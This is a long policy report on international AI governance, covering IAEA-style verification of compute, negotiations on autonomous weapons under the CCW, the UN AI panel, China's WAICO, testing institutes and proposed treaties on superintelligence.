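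*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) defends the comparison. Belfield sees considerable agreement among the main states that frontier AI could threaten national security. He notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that intrusive inspections came later. An AI body could likewise begin with a narrow task. But safeguards took decades to develop, and the example above shows how much a compute threshold can change in two years.

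In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes that an international body would need access and credibility to check what is done with advanced AI. Access means knowing where the largest data centres are, checking that nobody has removed chips or weights, and auditing the most powerful models. Credibility means that nearly everyone trusts the staff to be expert and neutral. He thinks chips should be easier to monitor than nuclear technology, because advanced chip production relies heavily on two companies, TSMC and ASML, while nine countries have nuclear weapons.

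Brundage's comparison makes AI look slightly easier to monitor than it is. The single supplier makes new chips easy to monitor, but the computing power needed for a dangerous model can fall from year to year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not. He does acknowledge that tracking the ten largest data centres or models would be much easier than tracking the top hundred or thousand.

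He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors in Iran could measure enriched uranium but could not tell whether the leadership had decided to build a bomb, a question on which the United States and Israel apparently disagreed. In AI, inspectors might know of every large data centre and still miss that a company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed down research.

*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) considers a proposal to confine the most advanced AI research to one secure international laboratory. States would accept this only if a trusted inspectorate could detect secret projects elsewhere. Wasil thinks the IAEA and the OPCW are good models for gathering evidence but poor ones for enforcement, which depends on the major powers. He expects compliance to vary with politics, so he sees an agreement as a way to gain time for safety research, not as a permanent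 barrier.

Technical studies of verification tend to set aside the question of whether governments would cooperate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) assumes that key decision-makers are committed to cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what should happen after someone finds a violation. These studies show what inspectors could do if governments let them in.

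The largest difference from the nuclear case could be how quickly a threat can develop. The 2015 Iran deal aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, which left time to negotiate if it broke the limits. Brundage thinks a dangerous change in an AI system might take months, hours or minutes, and that nobody yet knows which. If it can happen in hours, monthly inspections would come too late. Members would need continuous monitoring and a response, agreed in advance, that someone could carry out at once, such as cutting off a data centre's power.

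## Can robots and autonomous weapons be brought under the same kind of body?

Customs officers can find and count robots, which they can't do with a model's weights. In 2024 the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use, but nobody could count the copies of a model that anyone can download.

But a robot is often dangerous because of its software. In Ukraine, pilots steer most small attack drones over a video link. If the enemy jams the link, the pilot usually loses the drone, so manufacturers have added small computers that keep it heading for a target the pilot has already chosen. Different software on the same computer could let the drone choose the target itself. An inspector could not tell the two drones apart from the outside, and the owner could turn one into the other with a software update.

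### What the export rules catch

The oldest international limits on drones come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven governments set up in 1987 to stop the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Its strictest category almost entirely bans exports of drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The 500 kg limit is roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. Drones with the same range but a smaller payload fall into a second category, where each government decides case by case whether to allow an export. An exporter can't avoid the strict category by advertising a light payload, because the category depends on what the drone could carry if it were loaded with less fuel and more payload.

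Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia has launched at Ukrainian cities by the thousand, falls outside the strict category. It carries about 50 kg of explosive for well over 1,000 km. The whole aircraft weighs about 200 kg, so carrying less fuel could not raise its payload to anywhere near 500 kg.

A hobby drone can fall outside dual-use export control lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement's list covers drones that fly beyond the operator's sight if they can stay up for at least an hour, or for at least half an hour if they can also handle gusts of 46.3 km/h. Soldiers in Ukraine have dropped grenades from the Mavic 3, a camera drone made by the Chinese company DJI. DJI gives it a flight time of 46 minutes and a wind limit of 12 metres per second (43.2 km/h), so on those figures it misses the list by about 3 km/h. Governments could lower the thresholds, but they would then have to license huge numbers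 of drones that farmers, surveyors and film crews use. China makes most of the world's small drones and does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, though it has restricted exports of some drones since 2015 and expanded those controls in 2023.

None of these thresholds depends on whether a drone chooses its own targets. One entry on the missile regime's list does mention autonomous flight. It covers drones that can spray more than 20 litres of aerosol and so could spread a chemical or biological agent. But it treats a drone that navigates by itself the same as one that a pilot flies from out of sight.

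The missile regime isn't a treaty, so members can also reinterpret it. The United States tried for several years to get the other members to relax the rule for slow drones. In July 2020 it announced that it would treat drones flying below 800 km/h as if they belonged to the second category. American refusals to sell large armed drones had left much of the Middle Eastern market to Chinese manufacturers.

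### Civilian robots

Civilian safety rules deal more directly with what a robot does. The International Organization for Standardization, whose members are national standards bodies, publishes standards that address dangers such as crushing and unexpected movement in industrial robots and robots that help people at home. The standards are voluntary unless a government or a buyer requires them, and they are meant to prevent accidents, not deliberate attacks.

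Cars are a better precedent. Under a 1958 agreement run by the UN Economic Commission for Europe, countries write common technical regulations and accept one another's approvals of new vehicles. One of these regulations, in force since 2021, covers software updates. Manufacturers must track which software each type of vehicle runs. Before every update, they must check whether the update affects anything the regulators approved and, if it does, go back to the regulators.

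A similar rule could work for delivery or household robots, because it ties approval to the software as well as the machine. But it relies on manufacturers that want to sell openly, and neither the United States nor China belongs to the 1958 agreement.

### Talks since 2014

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons causing needless suffering or indiscriminate harm. Members add a protocol for each kind of weapon. They held their first informal meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014, and their group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems), began work in 2017. Any of the 128 members can block a decision. The newest protocol dates from 2003, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

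In 2023 the members asked the experts to agree on elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. From 2024 the experts worked on a draft known as the rolling text. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Under the draft, states should restrict other autonomous weapons by type of target, area, duration and number of attacks, and make sure someone can switch the weapon off in time. States would check their own compliance through legal reviews before deployment and internal investigations afterwards.

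The definition of an autonomous weapon took up much of the final session. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that it depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. He said that soldiers who pick out a particular enemy formation have chosen the targets, but a weapon still counts as autonomous if they give it a class of targets, such as tanks, and it decides which ones to attack. This definition deals sensibly with dual-use machines, but an inspector would have to examine the software to apply it. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

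The experts adopted their report by consensus in September 2026. It kept the definition and the need for human control, but Русsia, the United States and others weakened it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version no longer refers to design and development, or to whether a weapon is predictable, explainable or traceable. It also covers only the law of armed conflict, so it offers little guidance on police robots.

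The full membership met in November to decide the next step. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. A Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference instead told the experts to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, and that the talks ended after four in the morning.

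### Where the military powers stand

The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in each of the last three years. In October 2026, its disarmament committee approved a fourth, which calls on CCW members to move to negotiations. Podar's *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (2024) gives the total for 2023, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the 2025 vote, and Løvold gives the 2026 vote. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists the opponents in 2024.

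| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Included Russia and India |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Included Russia and the United States |
| 2026, committee only | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Support has stayed above 150 states, but the opposition has become more important because the United States and Israel both voted against the resolution in 2026. In 2024, Israel abstained, and the United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

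A government also gives up little by voting for a non-binding resolution. Fewer states have committed to negotiating a treaty, though their number is growing. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, counted 42 states ready to negotiate in September 2025. In September 2026 there were 76, of which 70 were CCW members. That was 55% of the membership, so the proposal would have fallen short even under a two-thirds rule. By November, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

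The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records the main powers' arguments. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The United States asked for more time to work out how existing law applies and suggested that states voluntarily share their practice. China supported developing rules under the convention, but only through a mandate acceptable to everyone. India wanted deliberations to continue and warned against stigmatising the technology. France could accept negotiations but was willing to compromise, and Britain stressed preserving consensus.

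### Checking who chose the target

Counting drones would do little to verify a ban on autonomous targeting. Ukraine alone made about two million drones in 2024, and that total doesn't show what software they run. Inspectors would need evidence that a person chose each target.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a way for states to show that a human had ordered an attack. Whenever an operator ordered one, the control station would save the video and the command in a file and calculate a short code, called a hash, from it. The state would give the hash to an international organisation and keep the file secret. If another state later accused it of using an autonomous weapon, inspectors could ask for the file on that attack and check that it matched the hash, which would differ if even a single frame had been changed.

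This scheme would ease the conflict between detecting cheating and protecting secrets, since inspectors would see only the records of one disputed attack. But it can't show that a state has no autonomous weapons in storage, and a state losing a war might stop keeping records. It also needs the kind of traceability that the experts removed from their report in September.

### Ways around the veto

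States that want a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as they did with landmines. In 1996 CCW members restricted anti-personnel mines but couldn't agree to ban them. Canada invited willing states to negotiate separately, and 122 signed a treaty banning the mines in December 1997. More than 160 states have since joined the treaty and have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined, but open trade in the mines almost stopped. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, then rose again as new wars broke out.

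The mine ban was weakest where governments felt most threatened. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have all recently left, and ThePrint links the European withdrawals to Russian threats. Autonomous weapons would probably be harder to stigmatise than mines, because jamming makes autonomy more useful and a government can't publicly destroy a software function as it can a pile of mines.

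A second option is a mandate from the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to three. China abstained but joined in 2020, while the United States signed and later said it wouldn't ratify. An Assembly mandate would therefore get past a veto but wouldn't oblige reluctant powers to join, though some might do so later.

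Governments can also settle for political declarations. In 2023 the United States launched one on responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 states endorsed, but Russia and China did not. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and the United States and China were not among them. Rivals can still agree on very narrow points. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later the United States and Russia opposed a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, which the disarmament committee approved by 115 votes to eight, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

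| Route | Who could block it | Verification it could carry |
|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | Any of 128 members | Reports and national legal reviews; inspections only if every member agreed |
| Separate treaty | No outsider | Reports and fact-finding missions, as under the landmine ban; perhaps attack records, among members only |
| General Assembly mandate | Enough states to defeat it in a vote | The same range, depending on what negotiators accept |
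| Political declaration | No one, though states can ignore it | Voluntary exchanges of information |

The landmine treaty's members have never used their power to send a formal fact-finding mission, so even the stronger options might provide little verification in practice. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to consider a process outside the current framework. Russia, India and South Africa have warned against moving the talks or creating parallel ones. South Africa's warning matters most for supporters of a treaty because South Africa wants negotiations too. A separate treaty would make the most sense if the 2028 deadline passes without a binding text, since starting one now would give the major powers an excuse to abandon the CCW talks.

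### One organisation or several?

The argument for a single organisation is that the same AI model can write software in a data centre and control a robot in a warehouse, so separate regulators might each assume that the other had tested it. A single body could also keep one register of accidents and employ experts who are hard to find.

Autonomous weapons don't need a frontier model, however. Take a small image-recognition network, with illustrative figures, that uses 10^10 operations to process one picture. Training needs about three times as many operations per picture. Showing the network 100,000 pictures 500 times each would take:

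3 × 10^10 × 100,000 × 500 = 1.5 × 10^18 operations

One H100 running at 40% of its top speed could do this in about an hour. That is almost seven million times less computation than the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, so inspectors watching large data centres would never notice it. Lowering the threshold enough to cover it would also cover student projects.

A body for frontier AI mainly needs the few states with leading developers, but one for autonomous weapons would need many more members because dozens of countries can build armed drones. Including weapons in the same agreement would give the military powers another reason to reject all of it.

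Dividing the work therefore seems better. An AI body would test advanced general-purpose models, including any that control robots, while vehicle, aviation and workplace regulators would approve the machines. Rules on choosing targets in war would stay in a separate agreement with its own members. The AI body and the machine regulators would have to work closely on general-purpose robots, because a developer's faulty update could change the behaviour of every connected machine in many countries on the same day.

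## Which international AI bodies exist or have been proposed, and what powers do they have?

No international organisation can inspect an AI company's data centres or stop a training run. The AI bodies that governments have created since 2020 assess evidence, host talks, compare testing methods or promise help to poorer countries. The European Union comes closest to being an international regulator. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, test the model and, since August 2026, fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But it has little power over a model that a company trains elsewhere and never offers in the EU.

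### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in one resolution on 26 August 2025. Governments supported it for different reasons. *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制* (Pan, 2025) reports that Iraq, speaking for China and a large group of developing countries, stressed fair access to AI and respect for sovereignty. Denmark, speaking for the EU, expected the two bodies to spread knowledge and expertise.

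The Secretary-General proposes the panel's members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The panel summarises existing research and may not tell governments what to do. It has no right to see unreleased models or training records, so it depends on what companies and researchers choose to publish.

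The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings in its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. The panel's main warning was that safeguards can't keep up with AI's growing abilities. It also described a dilemma for governments, which need scientific evidence to regulate AI well but may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. The report covers seven broad areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety. Security and the environment together form one of these areas, so the dangers that might justify an inspectorate are a small part of the panel's work.

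The panel published this report less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members. The UN's climate panel took about two years to publish its first report and now takes five to seven years for each full assessment. The AI panel plans a report every year, with shorter briefs on fast-moving subjects. That pace suits AI better, but it leaves less time for the line-by-line review with governments that gives the climate reports much of their political weight.

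The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Ministers, companies and campaigners take part, and the chairs write a summary. The meeting can't create obligations because it doesn't produce a negotiated decision, but it gives more than a hundred countries that are absent from other AI initiatives a place to raise complaints.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

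China has started its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. Besides China, they were Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 12 Asian countries and 10 African countries, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed at the end of July, according to *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (CCTV News, 2026).

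The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says it will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and try to ensure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, also lists wider access to AI technology and services as an aim. Neither account mentions inspections, binding safety rules or penalties.

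China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). China was the first country to do so, and WAICO had 38 founding members by then, according to Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman said China was still working to get the organisation running and that it would focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

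UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended WAICO's launch. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table". His presence gave WAICO some of the UN's legitimacy, although WAICO is not part of the UN.

WAICO's influence over its members will depend heavily on who funds it. If China provides most of the money, other members may hesitate to criticise a Chinese developer, even if each state has one vote. UNESCO's loss of American dues shows how much pressure one large contributor can apply.

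WAICO could still become useful for safety by attaching safety conditions to the computing power or training it provides, as the IAEA does with the nuclear projects it assists. The conditions would work less well for AI than for reactors, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and anyone can already download them. A government that disliked WAICO's conditions could use the models without its help.

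WAICO also lacks the members it would need to limit frontier AI. China is the only leading AI developer among its members. The United States and the Netherlands, the home countries of Nvidia and ASML, are not members.

### Testing a map of AI institutions

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares WAICO with 14 other AI institutions and agreements. It scores WAICO on its announced design because the paper was finished in June 2026, a month before the signing.

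The orientation score rates an institution's emphasis on each of five principles at 0, 0.5 or 1. It adds the ratings for sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracts those for rights and safety, so the total can range from −2 to +3. Breadth runs from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for universal membership. Formalisation runs from 0 to 5 and counts how many of these features an organisation has: a published charter, permanent staff, its own budget, voting rules and a clear list of members.

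| Institution or agreement | Who may join | Orientation | Breadth | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's 2023 AI governance initiative | Any state | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN panel and dialogue | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
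| Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) | States with shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | States with shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | States with shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a gap, because no established body was open to every state while also setting no conditions on members' values and putting development first. The eight Western-led institutions in the sample were also much better developed, averaging 3.4 points for formalisation, compared with 1.9 for the other seven.

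The empty position is partly a result of how the score is calculated. Three principles count towards the positive side and two towards the negative, so an institution that fully emphasised all five would score +1, not zero. UNESCO's recommendation, which is open to all states, scores +1. WAICO is one point further along, and a different judgement on a single principle could account for that difference.

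WAICO's breadth score also reflects its intended membership. It gets 1.00 because any state may join, but it had only 38 founding members in November. GPAI, a forum for mostly rich democracies that merged its work with the OECD's in 2024, gets 0.50 with about 44 member countries.

Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO's members would be mainly developing countries that the Western-led bodies leave out, and the signing has largely confirmed this. They also predicted that there would be no political test for joining. The signatories include one-party states such as Laos and Vietnam as well as Brazil, a democracy, so evidently there was no demanding test.

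The third prediction was that few countries would belong to both WAICO and GPAI. At least two, Brazil and Serbia, do. Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe's AI convention, which requires parties to protect democracy and human rights. The overlap is small, but it counts against the idea that governments are choosing between two camps. Joining both may have few downsides for a small country.

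All three predictions could also have come true if governments had signed mainly to stay on good terms with China. A better test of WAICO's appeal would be whether developing countries that distrust China join it for the benefits. A signed agreement and a list of founding members should already raise WAICO's score on formalisation.

### The network of testing institutes

AI safety institutes are government teams that test advanced models. Britain and the United States set up the first two after the 2023 AI Safety Summit. In November 2024 Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States formed an international network of such institutes. A year later they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

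The institutes try out tests together. In one exercise, they ran safety tests on two open models in ten languages and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. Such exercises could be important for a future agreement, because governments can hardly accept one another's test results if their testers reach different conclusions about the same model.

The network has no treaty and can't compel anyone to do anything. Its members usually see unreleased models only because companies let them. A change of government can also change an institute's purpose. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission that included guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

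China isn't a member of the network, although Chinese institutions formed their own AI safety association in 2025. The network has much of the expertise an international inspectorate would need, but it can't use that expertise on Chinese models, which the United States would most want checked.

### Three sets of promises

Governments and companies have recently turned to voluntary commitments, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the accord isn't limited to systems that surpass humans. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors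 will start work before those standards are set.

The accord is a national arrangement with American companies, but it covers more of frontier AI than most international agreements do. It has no Chinese participants, and because the companies made their promise to the White House, it gives other governments no right to see the audits.

France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China didn't sign. Neither did Google or Meta, although both companies accepted the White House's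 deadlines.

Britain wants a wider agreement, and on 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced plans for a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The prime minister's office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Russia, so the compact could bring in the states that matter most. But the G20 works by consensus, so any of those four could insist on a weaker text, as Russia and the United States did in the talks on autonomous weapons. G20 declarations also aren't binding.

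At or after the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 20 companies pledged to publish safety frameworks that define when a model would be too dangerous to develop or release. By the end of 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had counted 12 companies with such frameworks. The pledge changed what many companies published, and some might have published nothing without it. It is much harder to establish whether it changed how they built models, since each company set its own limits and judged its own compliance.

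### Seven jobs for an AI institution

*International AI Institutions* (Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, 2023) sorts proposals for new institutions into seven models by function. For each function, the table lists an older body with a similar role and the closest existing AI body.

| Function | Older example | Closest AI body in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build scientific consensus | UN climate panel | UN scientific panel |
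| Build political consensus and norms | UN climate conferences | Global Dialogue, AI summits |
| Coordinate national rules | ICAO | OECD, network of institutes |
| Enforce standards or restrictions | IAEA | None worldwide |
| Stabilise crises and respond to emergencies | Financial Stability Board | None |
| Do research together | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Joint tests by the network |
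| Share benefits and access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | WAICO, once it operates |

Governments have created the kinds of international AI bodies that restrict them least, those that discuss and assess AI rather than enforce rules. The lack of an emergency body is harder to explain, because a hotline and an agreed procedure for warning other countries would require few concessions. After Chernobyl, governments agreed on a convention for notifying each other of nuclear accidents within five months.

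Ho and colleagues made a shorter list in 2023, with four possible institutions and an objection to each.

- A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what experts agree on about advanced AI. The science is young, and governments may politicise the choice of experts. The UN panel resembles this proposal, and the American vote against its members bears out the second worry.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set safety standards, as in the plan for jurisdictional certification. The standards may fall behind the technology, and important states may not join.
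- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop advanced systems or buy access to them for countries that lack them. Many of those countries also lack electricity, data and trained staff, and wider access could help people misuse the technology.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers a large budget, plenty of compute and access to advanced models. It might draw safety researchers away from the companies whose models most need attention, and the companies might refuse access to protect their secrets.

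The Safety Project may be the easiest of the four for rivals to accept, because safety research doesn't require anyone to agree to limits. But some of that research would also help participants build more capable models. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful as a product or a weapon.

### Proposals for an agency

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organisation because they worried that separate national policies would conflict and be hard to reconcile. It would begin as a forum where governments and experts discussed policy and wrote non-binding standards, and it could adopt stronger rules later. Starting with non-binding standards makes it easier to attract members, but the climate negotiations show that governments can talk for years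 without adopting strong rules.

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman went further in 2021, proposing a hypothetical International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would promote peaceful uses and help states enforce a few global "red lines". Chesterman thought states had to be closely involved, since a harmful system might operate across many countries or have no clear home in any of them. But an AI agency would have less to bargain with than the IAEA. The nuclear powers offered reactors and expertise that other states couldn't easily get elsewhere, whereas AI is already spreading through open models and commercial services.

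*Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI's leaders, proposes a similar agency. It would cover only projects above a threshold of capability or compute, and could inspect them, require audits and restrict how companies deployed their systems. National governments would handle smaller models and questions such as what a chatbot may say. The paper also suggests that companies start following such rules voluntarily. The White House accord is a modest version of this voluntary step and does not create an agency. The narrow scope makes the plan more practical, but a company that helps set the threshold has an interest in where it falls.

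A UN advisory body considered the same idea in its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity* and decided not to recommend an agency yet. Instead, it proposed the panel and dialogue, exchanges on standards, a training network and a global fund to help poorer countries. It left open whether to create an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious. Al Jazeera reported that in November 2026 Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. He is about to leave office, so his successor will have to persuade governments to negotiate it.

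### Treaties to limit or ban superintelligence

Some researchers and campaigners want to stop the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. They think an agency that supervises the race would be too weak.

The draft agreement by MIRI researchers is the most detailed plan of this kind. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, move most AI chips into facilities that inspectors could watch, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. The limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and leading developers passed it years ago, so they would have to give up their main line of work. Supporters accept this because they expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable, but people who think the risk is small, or that safety methods will keep up,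 will find the restrictions absurd.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, is looser and has far more supporters. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A treaty would have to define how to recognise a system on the way to superintelligence, which the statement doesn't do.

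In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments have not done so. The campaign let governments choose the red lines. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons might attract wide support, but a limit on training would be hard to verify.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a single secure international laboratory with the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else. This would remove the pressure to beat rivals, but it would also put a very powerful technology under one organisation, so every member would need to trust its security and the people running it.

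### One central body or several?

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared central and scattered governance in *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020). A central body saves time and money, which matters most to small countries that can't send experts to dozens of meetings. It carries more political weight and makes it harder for governments to choose the forum most likely to give the answer they want. It can also combine issues in one bargain, such as access to AI in return for inspections.

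But a large organisation takes years to set up and is hard to reform if its founders design it badly. It may also have to choose between a strong agreement with few members and a weak one with many. According to Guey and colleagues' summary of the study, fragmentation has costs but lets competing forums experiment and adapt.

AI governance is already fragmented. Guey and colleagues cite a survey by Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg that covers more than a hundred institutions. It found no hierarchy among them, a concentration in Europe and little division of labour. For example, the Paris Call promises alerts about serious incidents, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report them to Brussels, and Britain wants the Manchester Compact to include disclosure. A company could have to report the same accident three times, while developers in China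 might not report it through any of these channels.

Older institutions offer some support for having more than one AI body. Russia's vetoes in the Security Council didn't end the investigation of chemical attacks in Syria, and its vetoes in the Wassenaar Arrangement didn't prevent new export controls, because other states could act elsewhere. Separate bodies can also merge later, as GPAI did with the OECD's work.

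Overlap is riskier between inspectorates than between scientific panels. Two scientific panels cost little and can correct each other. Bengio, for instance, has led both a separate international report on AI safety and work on the UN panel's report. But suppose two inspectorates each monitored only companies with more than 20,000 advanced chips in its territory, and they didn't share records. A company could keep 14,500 chips in each territory and escape both, although its 29,000 chips together would be enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. Inspectors therefore need a common register of chips, even if they work for different organisations.

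WAICO and the Western-led bodies could run separate programmes for training and access and keep a joint register of the largest data centres. The register would require the United States and China to share records that neither now gives to any international body.

The last table scores the main existing institutions on four features that founders have to choose: membership, UN tie, mandate and verification. For membership, an institution scores 2 if both leading AI states, the United States and China, belong, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. For its UN tie, it scores 2 if it is a UN body and 1 if it has a formal agreement with the UN. For its mandate, it scores 2 if it has binding rules in force and 1 if it has a treaty that states have signed but are still ratifying. For verification, it scores 2 if it can demand access and 1 if it uses voluntary tests or self-reporting. Only the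 UN panel and dialogue include both the United States and China, and only the EU can demand access to models.

| Institution | Membership | UN tie | Mandate | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 2 (all UN members, though the US opposes the panel) | 2 | 0 (advice and discussion) | 0 |
| WAICO | 1 (China) | 0 (independent) | 1 | 0 (none announced) |
| Network of testing institutes | 1 (United States) | 0 | 0 | 1 (tests with companies' consent) |
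| GPAI | 1 (United States) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Council of Europe convention | 1 (United States, signed only) | 0 | 1 | 1 (states report on themselves) |
| EU AI Act | 0 (27 EU states) | 0 | 2 | 2 (Commission can demand documents and test models) |
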